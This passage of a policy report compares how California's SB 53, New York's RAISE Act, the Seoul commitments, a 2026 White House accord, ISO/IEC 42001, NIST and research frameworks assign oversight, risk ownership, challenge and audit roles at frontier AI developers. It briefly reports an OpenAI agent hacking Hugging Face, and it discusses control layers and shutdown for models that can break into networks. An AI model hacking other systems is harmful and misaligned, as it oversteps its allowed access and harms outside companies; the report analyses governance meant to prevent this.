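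A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. She can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. If she sues over retaliation, she first has to show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

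SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it unclear who should receive a concern about the chief executive. SB 53 partly solves this problem because the other directors would still see the report.

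That quarterly delivery is the only part of SB 53 that involves the board. Directors learn what concerns employees have reported, but the law does not require them to act on those concerns or to receive regular reports from the people who manage the risks.

A recent case shows the limits of relying on employees to raise concerns. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of its agents hacked Hugging Face. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. SB 53 would have protected the employees who reported concerns only if they had duties related to risk and had reason to believe there was a violation or a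 danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even then, it would have protected their jobs but given no one the power to delay the tests.

### The audit that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed that duty to address opponents' concerns. Industry groups opposed the bill or wanted changes to it, while Anthropic supported it.

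Two weaker provisions on third-party assessment remain. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in the assessments, though it could comply by reporting that it used none.

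California does some checking itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the state relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the summaries on internal use, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company, interview its risk staff or order an audit. Ziosi et al. acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

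Still, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company whose framework described an audit committee that didn't exist would risk breaking this law, though an outsider would have trouble finding out that the committee was made up.

### New York follows in January 2027

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, but its duties do not begin until 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). Large frontier developers will have to implement, publish and follow frameworks for managing risk, as in California. The amendments deliberately brought the act closer to California's law, after the governor objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's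 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York therefore has the same weakness on roles as California. The company decides who oversees and who challenges, and then has to do what it said it would. An early version of the bill included independent audits, but the final act does not require them. The act also has no equivalent of California's protections for covered employees, so comparable employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

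New York is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), whereas California normally allows 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that these maximums are a tenth of those in the original act.

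The most important difference may be who enforces the RAISE Act. Large developers must register by 1 January with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general announced her own AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The new office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board, so its staff are used to telling companies which roles to create. They have not yet tried this with AI developers, and the act may or may not allow it.

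A similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027, so companies may soon have to comply with laws in three states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Voluntary commitments came before these laws. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

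The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. That last promise goes further than SB 53, which requires a company to describe its thresholds but does not require it to stop when a model crosses them, unless the company's own framework says it will.

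In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. The commitments don't specify the roles, so a company could let its head of research decide whether her own model had crossed a threshold. They mention outside evaluators and governments as possible sources of evidence, and companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk.

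The voluntary commitments matter now mainly because they led companies to write safety frameworks and then led California to make it compulsory to have and follow one.

### The White House accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. But it spends many of them on roles. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

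- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems

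This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The teams that run the controls are the first line, and the board committee is the governing body. The committee receives reports from both those teams and the auditors, so the chief executive is not its only source of information. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent, and the EU code describes a board committee only as one way to comply. Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, accepted this one.

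It is unclear whether the accord's second layer is a second-line function or internal audit. A team that checks whether other people's controls work sounds like internal audit, and the accord's fourth layer refers to internal auditors. But the deadlines that the White House published in December describe "an internal team to monitor model safety", which is second-line work. A team that does both jobs will audit its own monitoring. If the team only checks controls, the accord gives nobody the task of objecting before a decision is made.

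That gap would matter in a case like OpenAI's. The accord's layers concern whether controls work and whether the company repairs them. The team, the auditor and the committee could criticize executives afterwards for rushing a test, but the accord gives none of them a say beforehand. It also lacks the Seoul commitments' promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The accord also addresses the company as a whole and does not name an executive responsible for the risk, so each signatory can decide whether the head of research, the chief executive or someone else is accountable when a control fails.

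### Deadlines, and who audits the auditors

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them as follows, with SpaceX now in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
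|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board's independent committee, which would check whether the company is complying |

As of 6 December, none of these dates had passed. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest, since a company could keep it by aiming to hold a meeting, even if it failed to hold one. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every date and still have no audit results for years.

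The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would check. This could work well if the auditors comment on the drafts, although they would then be checking companies against standards they had helped write. Because the standards are internal in either case, an auditor may confirm that a company meets a low standard, as a certifier can under ISO/IEC 42001. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, which might narrow the differences between them over time.

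Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assessments and certified Anthropic's management system. National bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 and can check their competence, but the published deadlines do not include one for accrediting the accord's auditors or agreeing on their qualifications. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover very different kinds of firm. A model evaluator might find that a safeguard fails under attack but never ask who ignored the warning, while an accounting firm might ask who ignored the warning but not find that the safeguard fails.

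Duball reports that nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding". Elon Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework, a description that fits the meetings between companies better than the outside audits. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, and noted that an audit will not stop an incident. But he also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

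Microsoft did not sign, though it develops its own models and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the accord's last paragraph, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

### Berkeley's profile: who has the information?

Researchers have had more freedom to design roles because they have not needed companies to agree. Three frameworks are aimed at developers of highly capable models, and each addresses a different problem.

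Barrett, Jackson, Murphy and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted NIST's framework in their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (version 1.1, 2025). The profile keeps NIST's structure and adds guidance for companies whose models other products run on. A developer that follows it therefore starts with NIST's roles, including executives who take responsibility for risk decisions and assessors who did not build the system.

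The profile mainly adds guidance on how companies should divide the work. Under its guidance on Govern 2.1, an organization should take on the risk management tasks for which it has the necessary information and capability, or has far more information and capability than others in the supply chain. In the earlier example of the hiring-software company, the supplier of the language model should test it for dangerous capabilities, since only the supplier can examine the model and its training. If the supplier leaves a test to its customers, probably nobody will do it. The hiring company should test whether its own product ranks older applicants unfairly.

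The profile also recommends that developers set limits on unacceptable risk, have red teams look for dangerous capabilities, and check the results when deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development. This last step extends risk management to the decision to train a model, not only the decision to sell it. But the guidance covers when to decide and what evidence to use, not who should decide, so a head of research could follow it carefully and still make the decision.

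### SaferAI's framework: risk owners, challengers and auditors

Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in response to what they saw as a gap between AI companies' practices and risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several of them worked at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. The framework's four parts cover identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

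Of the three, the governance part is closest to the three lines model. Risk owners manage particular risks, other specialists advise and challenge them, internal auditors check the work independently, and the board oversees it. A developer that set this up would have someone in each of the roles a bank uses to manage and oversee risk.

The second part matters as much for these roles as the governance part. The company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and then translates it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous a model might be, such as its score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, such as how often they block attempts at misuse. The thresholds are paired, so if the risk indicator reaches a given level, the control indicator must reach a matching level to keep the remaining risk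 within the tolerance.

Such pairs would give a challenger more than an opinion to rely on. If a new model passes the threshold for hacking ability and the safeguards fall short of the matching level, a risk specialist can point to two numbers that executives accepted months earlier, and an auditor can later check whether anyone ignored them. The paper also recommends that developers do much of this work before the final training run, when they have more time to argue and less pressure to release.

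Choosing the numbers is much harder. Developers have no record of past disasters to check them against, so the link between a test score and the real risk depends heavily on judgment. Whoever makes that judgment has a great deal of power, even in a company with a well-staffed second line.

### Shanghai and Concordia: lines that trigger action

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It has six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, and relies on two kinds of threshold: red lines, which mark intolerable risks, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line.

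The two lines divide models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can deploy a model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and tighter control of deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The zones partly serve the purpose of a challenger, because they limit what managers may do before anyone has to object. They do this only if whoever assigns a model to a zone is willing to give an unwelcome answer.

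The governance stage covers internal mechanisms, transparency and outside scrutiny, emergency controls, and regular updates. Emergency controls are a useful addition for a frontier developer because a committee that meets quarterly cannot stop an agent that is breaking into another company's computers. Someone on duty needs the authority to shut it down immediately.

### Which roles are binding?

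The table puts the same four questions to each document.

| Document | Who oversees? | Who owns the risk? | Who challenges? | Who gives assurance? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company decides; directors see staff reports every quarter | The company | Nobody in particular; the law protects some staff who report dangers | No audit; the company describes its use of third parties | Binding since January 2026 |
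| RAISE Act | The company decides | The company | The company decides | No audit | Binding from January 2027 |
| Seoul commitments | The company decides | The company | The company decides | Outside evaluators, where appropriate | Promised |
| White House accord | Independent board committee | The company; teams run the controls | Possibly the internal team | Internal team and external auditor | Promised |
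| Berkeley profile | Executives, following NIST | The organization best placed to act | Red teams and assessors who did not build the model | Independent assessors, following NIST | Advised |
| SaferAI framework | Board | Named risk owners | Specialists who advise and challenge | Internal audit | Advised |
| Shanghai–Concordia framework | Internal governance mechanisms | The developer | Yellow and red lines limit managers' choices | Transparency and outside scrutiny | Advised |

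In the US documents, the more specific a role is, the less binding it tends to be. The main exception is the anonymous reporting channel, which SB 53 requires and describes in some detail. The EU's code of practice also departs partly from this pattern, because its detailed roles are optional but the duties behind them are mandatory.

A role that a developer has promised or been advised to create can become binding if the developer writes it into the framework that SB 53 requires. For example, if Anthropic included the accord's board committee in its framework and the committee did not do what the framework described, California's attorney general could sue. The same would apply to SaferAI's paired thresholds.

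A company could avoid this by keeping the accord's roles out of its framework. But if it falsely announced that an outside auditor had found its controls against catastrophic risk effective, it could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. SB 53 therefore gives the accord a little legal force in California that it lacks under federal law, as long as Congress does not override the state law.

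## Were these documents written for developers or for organizations that use AI?

ISO, IEC and NIST wrote for organizations that build AI and those that use it. The IIA wrote mainly for auditors at organizations that adopt AI, often from a supplier, and government auditors wrote for public agencies, which both build and buy it. None of these documents excludes frontier developers, but they usually describe a developer that builds a system for a known purpose. A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model first and learns later what most people will do with it.

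### A model is only one part of a system

A model is the trained component that turns an input, such as a borrower's records, into an output, such as a credit score. A system is the model plus whatever people need to use it. At the bank, the system includes the program that fetches the borrower's records, the score below which the bank refuses a loan, and the screen that shows the loan officer the result.

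The general documents mostly concern AI systems rather than models. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for a given set of objectives. None of the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains the word "model". The guidance in Annex B, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces, mentions models mostly as parts of a larger system. It lists them with algorithms and tools as "tooling resources", and notes that an organization can deploy a model separately from its software.

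The distinction between a model and a system hardly matters to the bank, which has one credit model in one lending system. But a frontier developer's model may have thousands of uses. The language model inside the hiring software might also summarize medical records for one customer and write code for another, and each of these systems affects different people. Only the supplier can examine the model's training, but it may not know that anyone uses the model to rank applicants. If a document calls only for an assessment of each system, it is unclear who should assess the model, whose flaws can affect every system that uses it.

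A company can also use a model before there is a product. Engineers who write code with an unreleased model are using an AI system, because they combine the model with a coding tool and the company's files. A rule about every AI system an organization uses would cover them, but a rule that starts with a product launch would not. It is harder to classify a model that is still in training and has been run only in automated tests. The model and its test software probably count as a system under NIST's definition, but a company could reasonably disagree.

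### The scope clause and the list of roles

The scope clause of ISO/IEC 42001 applies the standard to any organization that "provides or uses products or services that utilize AI systems". That phrase omits developing AI, but the same clause describes the standard as helping organizations that "develop, provide or use" AI systems, and an annex on different sectors also names developers. The omission therefore looks more like loose drafting than a decision to leave developers out.

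It has little practical effect in any case, since every company that sells access to a model provides a service that uses AI. On a literal reading, the clause would exclude only a laboratory that neither released nor used its models. The online shop that sells ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the original edition of the standard, lists vendors that develop AI products and platforms among the typical users, though the shop has a commercial reason to describe a wide market.

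Clause 4.1 then requires an organization to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and to determine its roles with respect to them. A note lists six kinds of role and refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology, for details. The last column of this table applies these roles to the hiring software.

| Role | Examples in the note | In the hiring example |
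|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Providers of AI platforms, products or services | The model's supplier; the hiring-software company |
| AI producer | Developers, designers, testers, deployers and others | The supplier; the hiring company's engineers |
| AI customer | AI users | The hiring company, when it buys the model; employers |
| AI partner | System integrators, data providers | A firm that sells training data |
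| AI subject | People whose data the system processes | Job applicants |
| Relevant authority | Policymakers, regulators | A regulator of employment practices |

These roles can determine which requirements and controls apply to an organization, and to what extent. A frontier developer has at least three of them. It is a producer when it trains a model, a provider when it sells access, and a user when its own engineers work with the model. The standard's roles therefore cover such a company, including its internal use of AI.

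However, ISO and IEC count deployers, and even people who buy AI, as kinds of "AI producer". This may be because the ten kinds of producer match, one for one, the ten groups of tasks in NIST's framework, which the note also cites. The word "producer" on a certificate, including OpenAI's, is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the auditors looked at model training.

### More controls on building than on buying

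Annex A's controls are another way to test who the standard is for. The count below sorts each control into one of three groups, based only on the sentence that states it. A control counts as building if it concerns specifying, designing, developing or testing a system, or managing the data that goes into it. It counts as using or buying if it concerns how the organization uses a system or deals with its suppliers. The rest count as shared, because both a builder and a user could need them.

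| Group | Controls | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A.6.1.2, A.6.1.3, A.6.2.2 to A.6.2.4, A.7.2 to A.7.6 | 10 |
| Using or buying | A.9.2 to A.9.4, A.10.3 | 4 |
| Shared, such as policies, impact assessments, monitoring and information for users | All others | 24 |

Some of the ten controls on building are debatable, because a careful buyer may also specify requirements, test a system before accepting it, and check the data it feeds in. If the six controls on those subjects move to the shared group, four controls on building and four on using or buying remain. If instead every control under the headings on the system's life cycle and its data counts as building, the split is 14 to 4. Controls on using or buying don't outnumber those on building in any of these counts, so it would be wrong to describe Annex A as a list for organizations that buy AI.

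But "building" here means building a system for a particular job. The guidance recommends documenting why the organization wants the system, such as a business case, a customer's request or government policy. It says test data should represent the "intended domain of use" and performance criteria should depend on the task. The tasks it gives as examples are classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction (simplifying data by reducing the number of variables). The list isn't meant to be complete, but it fits scoring borrowers and ranking applicants well and doesn't fit writing an essay or a computer program.

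The controls on suppliers and customers do cover a company that sells a model to others. The guidance on A.10.2, the control on dividing responsibilities, mentions parties that provide "algorithms and models". A supplier can deal with some risks by giving customers the information they need to manage those risks themselves, such as the limits of the uses for which a system is valid. Under the guidance, a buyer should require the supplier to correct a component that does not perform as intended, though a company of 50 people may struggle to require anything of a frontier developer.

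### An assessment that starts from a use

The mandatory clauses depend more than the controls do on knowing how a system will be used. Under clause 6.1.1, an organization determines its risks according to the system's domain, application context and intended use. Clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing what the "development, provision or use" of AI systems could do to people and societies. However, its list of what the assessment must determine omits development and covers only the consequences of the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The assessment must also take account of the specific technical and social context in which the organization deploys the system.

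The hiring company can meet this requirement by considering job applicants, employers and discrimination law, but its supplier cannot describe thousands of contexts one by one. The supplier could declare a broad purpose, such as helping with any lawful task, and then assess foreseeable misuse, which would cover a lot. A note to clause 6.1.1 also lets an organization consider systems in groups, so the supplier might do one assessment for medical uses and another for coding. This is a legitimate way to apply the standard to a general-purpose model, but the supplier has to decide for itself how broad the groups should be, and a single assessment covering all business customers would reveal little about any of them.

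Internal use fits the clause better than public release does. When a developer gives an unreleased model to its own engineers, it can describe the context in detail because it knows who they are, what they do with the model and which computers the model can reach. But the developer may not treat this as deployment, a term that ISO/IEC 42001 does not itself define. Control A.6.2.5 requires a system to meet the appropriate requirements before deployment. If the developer thinks deployment begins when customers get access, it may not apply this control until its engineers have used the model for months.

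### NIST's cast of actors

NIST is more explicit that it wants developers as readers. Its framework is for organizations "designing, developing, deploying, or using AI systems", and its main audience is the people who do or manage this work, whom it calls AI actors. An appendix sorts their work into ten groups of tasks:

- design
- development
- deployment
- operation and monitoring
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation
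- human factors, such as making a system suit the people who use it
- advice from experts in the field where people use the system
- impact assessment
- procurement
- governance and oversight

The development group covers creating, choosing, training and testing models, so the people who train a frontier model clearly belong to it. Procurement is the only group that mainly concerns buying, and it covers buying models as well as finished products. Judging by these groups, the framework is about as neutral between developers and organizations that use AI as it could be.

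The order of work in NIST's life cycle, however, fits a company that uses AI somewhat better than it fits a frontier developer. The cycle starts in what NIST calls the application context, where designers settle a system's concept and objectives, and where risk management ideally starts too. Data and model building come next, then deployment, and the cycle then returns to the application context for operation and monitoring. The bank would work in this order, deciding to score borrowers before it builds or buys a model. A frontier developer trains a model before most of the model's applications exist. NIST's deployment tasks, which include checking that a system works with older software and managing organizational change, also mostly suit a company that is adopting a tool.

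NIST recognizes that a developer who releases a pre-trained model may see its risks differently from someone who deploys it for a specific use. The deployer may not realize that this use creates risks the developer did not foresee. The developer often lacks information about how people will use its system. It may also measure risk differently from its customers, and may not disclose how it does so. NIST says that all of them share responsibility for making the system trustworthy, which is sensible but leaves them to decide how to divide that responsibility.

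A frontier developer also appears in the appendix as a "third-party entity", NIST's term for an outside organization that provides data, models or systems. NIST warns that these organizations' technology can be opaque and that their tolerance for risk may differ from the buyer's. This passage is written for the organization that acquires the technology, and it treats the developer as a source of risk to manage. The framework therefore addresses a frontier developer directly in its list of tasks and discusses it as another organization's supplier a page later.

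### The IIA's typical organization has a supplier

The IIA's *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial*, the public Portuguese edition of its framework, leans much more toward organizations that use AI. The surveys it cites near the beginning are about adoption. In one, 42% of companies used AI and another 40% were exploring it. In a second, 79% of respondents had at least some exposure to generative AI. The IIA recommends that auditors start by asking how the organization uses AI. If nobody is sure, it suggests trying the IT department first, because technology staff tend to experiment with AI more than others.

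Such questions are useful at a bank or a hospital, where a department may have bought an AI tool without telling anyone. At a company whose main business is training models, the auditors already know that it uses AI. An inventory could still help them find out which teams have access to unreleased models, but the IIA does not give this example.

The IIA's advice on suppliers assumes that an organization gets its AI from outside developers. It says auditors should find out whether an outside company stores or processes the organization's data, and consider that company's own suppliers. Management should obtain a SOC report, in which an independent assessor examines a supplier's internal controls, and make sure that any weaknesses it lists do not endanger the organization's data. Contracts should include a right to audit. The IIA also wants management to look at how outside developers test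 their algorithms, and suggests adding a question about AI to the organization's policy on managing suppliers.

This advice assumes that suppliers will produce such reports and accept audits. The IIA's example of moving to a more open supplier also assumes that the buyer has an alternative. The advice may work well with a small software vendor, but a customer that buys access to a frontier model on standard terms will probably find it harder to negotiate a right to audit, and there are few comparable suppliers. In these passages, a frontier developer is the supplier that other companies' auditors should question. Its own internal auditors could still use some of the advice, since frontier developers also depend on others for data and computing.

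The framework also covers organizations that build AI. If an organization has developed and deployed its own AI, auditors should ask the AI or data science team to explain which algorithms it has deployed, what data they use, and what their limits, risks and ethical implications are. The IIA notes that existing rules on software development and change management may apply to AI projects. It also lists the computing resources AI can need, from ordinary workstations to supercomputers, and names commercial platforms for developing it.

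These passages describe a company with a data science team that builds tools for its own business, often with outside help. The checklist at the end has the same emphasis. At least five of its roughly 70 items concern third parties, and the item about talking to the AI or data science team is marked "if applicable". The checklist mentions the three lines model but no AI models. The IIA also says finance staff should track the return on AI projects, which may raise revenue, reduce costs or improve efficiency. A frontier developer has reasons to do all this, but the IIA evidently had in mind companies that use AI in some other line of business.

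### Public auditors follow the government's work

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes the readers of its AI accountability framework in different ways. In its summary, GAO refers to agencies and others that are "considering, selecting, and implementing AI systems", which sounds like buyers. On its page introducing the framework, GAO says that entities designing, developing, deploying and monitoring AI can use it. *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, in the INTOSAI Journal for public auditors, likewise mentions organizations that build, purchase and deploy AI.

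Public auditors' guidance covers both developing and using AI because the bodies they audit include both developers and buyers. The Australian tax office built its own models, the US tax agency relied on contractors for some of its tools, and two of the Dutch organizations had outsourced their algorithms. The white paper by the five European audit institutions likewise covers both how an algorithm was developed and how it affects citizens.

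But these agencies build AI to carry out a public task, such as checking tax claims. GAO developed its framework to support accountability in "government programs and processes", so its auditors can start from what a program is supposed to achieve. A general-purpose model becomes part of a government program only when an agency adopts it for one. The public auditors' guides therefore fit developers inside government well, but they fit frontier developers mainly when an agency is their customer.

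### Neutral by design, or built around a use?

On one reading, the documents are neutral by design. NIST aimed to make its framework apply to any AI technology, whatever its use, and ISO and IEC wrote a standard for organizations of every size and type. Such documents cannot discuss every activity in detail. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to banks even though it does not explain how to score borrowers, so the lack of instructions for training a frontier model does not mean that it excludes frontier developers. Its clauses, list of roles and controls all cover development. A frontier developer can set its own risk criteria, define the stages of its own life cycle, and add controls for training runs and internal use.

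On the other reading, the documents are general in wording but built around deployment. A bank can apply clause 6.1.4 almost as written, while a frontier developer has to decide what counts as a system, when deployment begins and how to group thousands of uses. The non-binding examples matter too, because staff and auditors with little experience of AI will rely on them. An ISO and IEC annex lists health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy, all sectors where people apply AI. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include training general-purpose models.

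The first reading is right about who may use the ISO standard and NIST's framework, and the count of controls supports it. The second is right about the IIA's framework, but "built around deployment" does not quite describe the other two, which also discuss system development at length. Both assume that the system has an intended use. A bank that trains its own credit model is a developer and will find most of its work covered, but a frontier developer has to adapt both documents whenever it makes a decision about a model before knowing what the model will be used for.

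NIST's 2023 framework allows for this kind of adaptation through supplementary profiles on "models or applications that can be used across use cases or sectors", and gives the use of large language models as an example. The Generative AI Profile and the Berkeley researchers' profile are both of this kind.

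## Would following these documents control the risks of frontier development?

Following these documents would make it clearer who let a company use a dangerous model, but it would not reliably keep the company from using it. Each document leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice restrains developers most, because they must be able to defend that decision to a regulator. Outside reviews of Anthropic also suggest that experts still find it hard to judge how dangerous a frontier model is, no matter who is assigned to do it.

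### A dangerous result six days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to all its engineers next Wednesday. They would use it to write code and give it access to the company's files, and some would leave it working overnight. On the Thursday before the launch, testers find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, which the previous model could not do. The head of testing wants to delay the launch by a month. The head of research thinks the company's monitoring would catch any misuse and does not want to lose a month to competitors.

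If the company does only what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, it should reassess the risk, because clause 8.2 calls for a new assessment when there are significant changes. No clause specifies who must be told the result. The "designated management" must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, and the company may have designated the head of research. She can record that monitoring is enough and go ahead on Wednesday. She would break a rule only if the company's own criteria prohibited giving staff a model with this ability.

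Under the IIA's framework, more people should hear about the result. Risk managers should assess it, and managers should report bad news to senior executives and the board. But the framework leaves the choice of response to "the organization", and the risk managers have no power to delay the launch. The internal auditors can later tell the board that the head of research overrode an objection, and that prospect might make her more careful.

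NIST's framework makes executives responsible for the decision. If the company also adopts the Playbook's suggestions on testing, the head of testing reports to someone outside research, so the result reaches someone other than the head of research. The framework's Manage 2.4 outcome also calls for people with clear responsibility for switching off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. That would help if the model attacked a network next Friday, but it helps less on Thursday, because breaking into networks at the testers' request is not a malfunction.

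The EU code is the only one of the four that singles out this danger. It requires every signatory to assess the risk of cyberattacks. The company must also define measurable levels of risk in advance, based on what its models can do, and may give the model to its engineers only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Under the code's detailed arrangement of roles, the executive who conducts the assessment does not run research. But the code does not specify who makes the final decision, so the chief executive could still side with the head of research.

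| Document | Who must hear about the result? | Who may accept the risk? | Who can stop the launch? | Who checks afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whoever the company's procedures name | "Designated management", possibly the head of research | Whoever the company gives that power | Objective internal auditors, who report to managers |
| IIA framework | Risk managers, senior executives and the board should hear | "The organization" | Management; risk managers can only object | Internal audit, which reports to the board |
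| NIST framework and Playbook | Executives; testers may report outside development | Executives, within the company's risk tolerance | Executives, or people they give the power to | Assessors who did not build the model; audit is a suggestion |
| EU code | The risk executive, and the board committee as overseer | The company, by its own criteria | The company, which must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | An assurance provider, for the board; the AI Office can also investigate |

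A company could combine the documents. NIST's separate testing managers would keep the head of research from holding back the result, the EU code's risk levels would show whether the model had crossed a risk threshold, and the IIA's auditors would tell the board what happened. The company would still have to add the power to stop a launch, which matters most before Wednesday. For example, it could let the risk executive suspend any launch until the chief executive overruled her in writing.

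### Can a company add what the documents leave out?

A defender of the general documents could object that this example assumes the developer does only the bare minimum. ISO/IEC let organizations add their own controls, so the developer could add one that lets only testers use a model with strong hacking abilities until the risk executive approves wider access. Internal auditors would then check whether staff followed it, and outside auditors could too if the company's certificate covered research.

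This is the best argument that the standard fits frontier developers, because it turns a company's private intention into a rule that somebody else tests. But a company willing to write such a rule is probably not the most worrying one, and a less cautious competitor can leave it out and hold the same certificate. The company that wrote the rule can also delete it a week before a launch. However, somebody has to decide to delete it, and a director can ask about that decision more easily than about a rule that never existed.

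Shared roles also make outside checks easier. A regulator who visits five developers can ask each for the manager who accepted a particular risk, and for the last audit report. Government auditors found the Australian tax office's unused ethics panel in much this way. However, shared titles help only if the regulator also asks what each person can do, because one company's "chief risk officer" may be able to suspend a launch while another's can only write to the head of research.

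### Who should set the limit?

None of the general documents sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The EU code leaves companies to set their own thresholds. At the developer in the example, the executives who want to launch on Wednesday may have written those thresholds.

A standards body has good reason not to set fixed thresholds, because a standard takes years to revise and models change every few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two risks among the changes since the company's previous report. The two risks are the automation of AI research and the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. If ISO and IEC had written thresholds into their standard in 2023, developers would probably be working around them by now.

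But this is a reason to update thresholds often, not to let executives set them alone. A board could approve them, or a regulator could publish them and revise them every few months. Aviation and banking regulators also deal with changing technical limits.

Companies' own safety frameworks do not reliably cover what the standards and auditing guidance leave out. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can be deadly. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not set a numerical risk tolerance or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored only 52%.

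The researchers are from SaferAI, whose own framework, described earlier, takes a similar approach, so a developer could reasonably dispute their choice of criteria. The low scores also reflect what companies wrote down, not how they behave. Still, the study is evidence both for and against the general standards. Ideas from older industries, such as risk tolerances and named risk owners, were specific enough to expose gaps at frontier developers. But a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without the two things most of the frameworks lacked.

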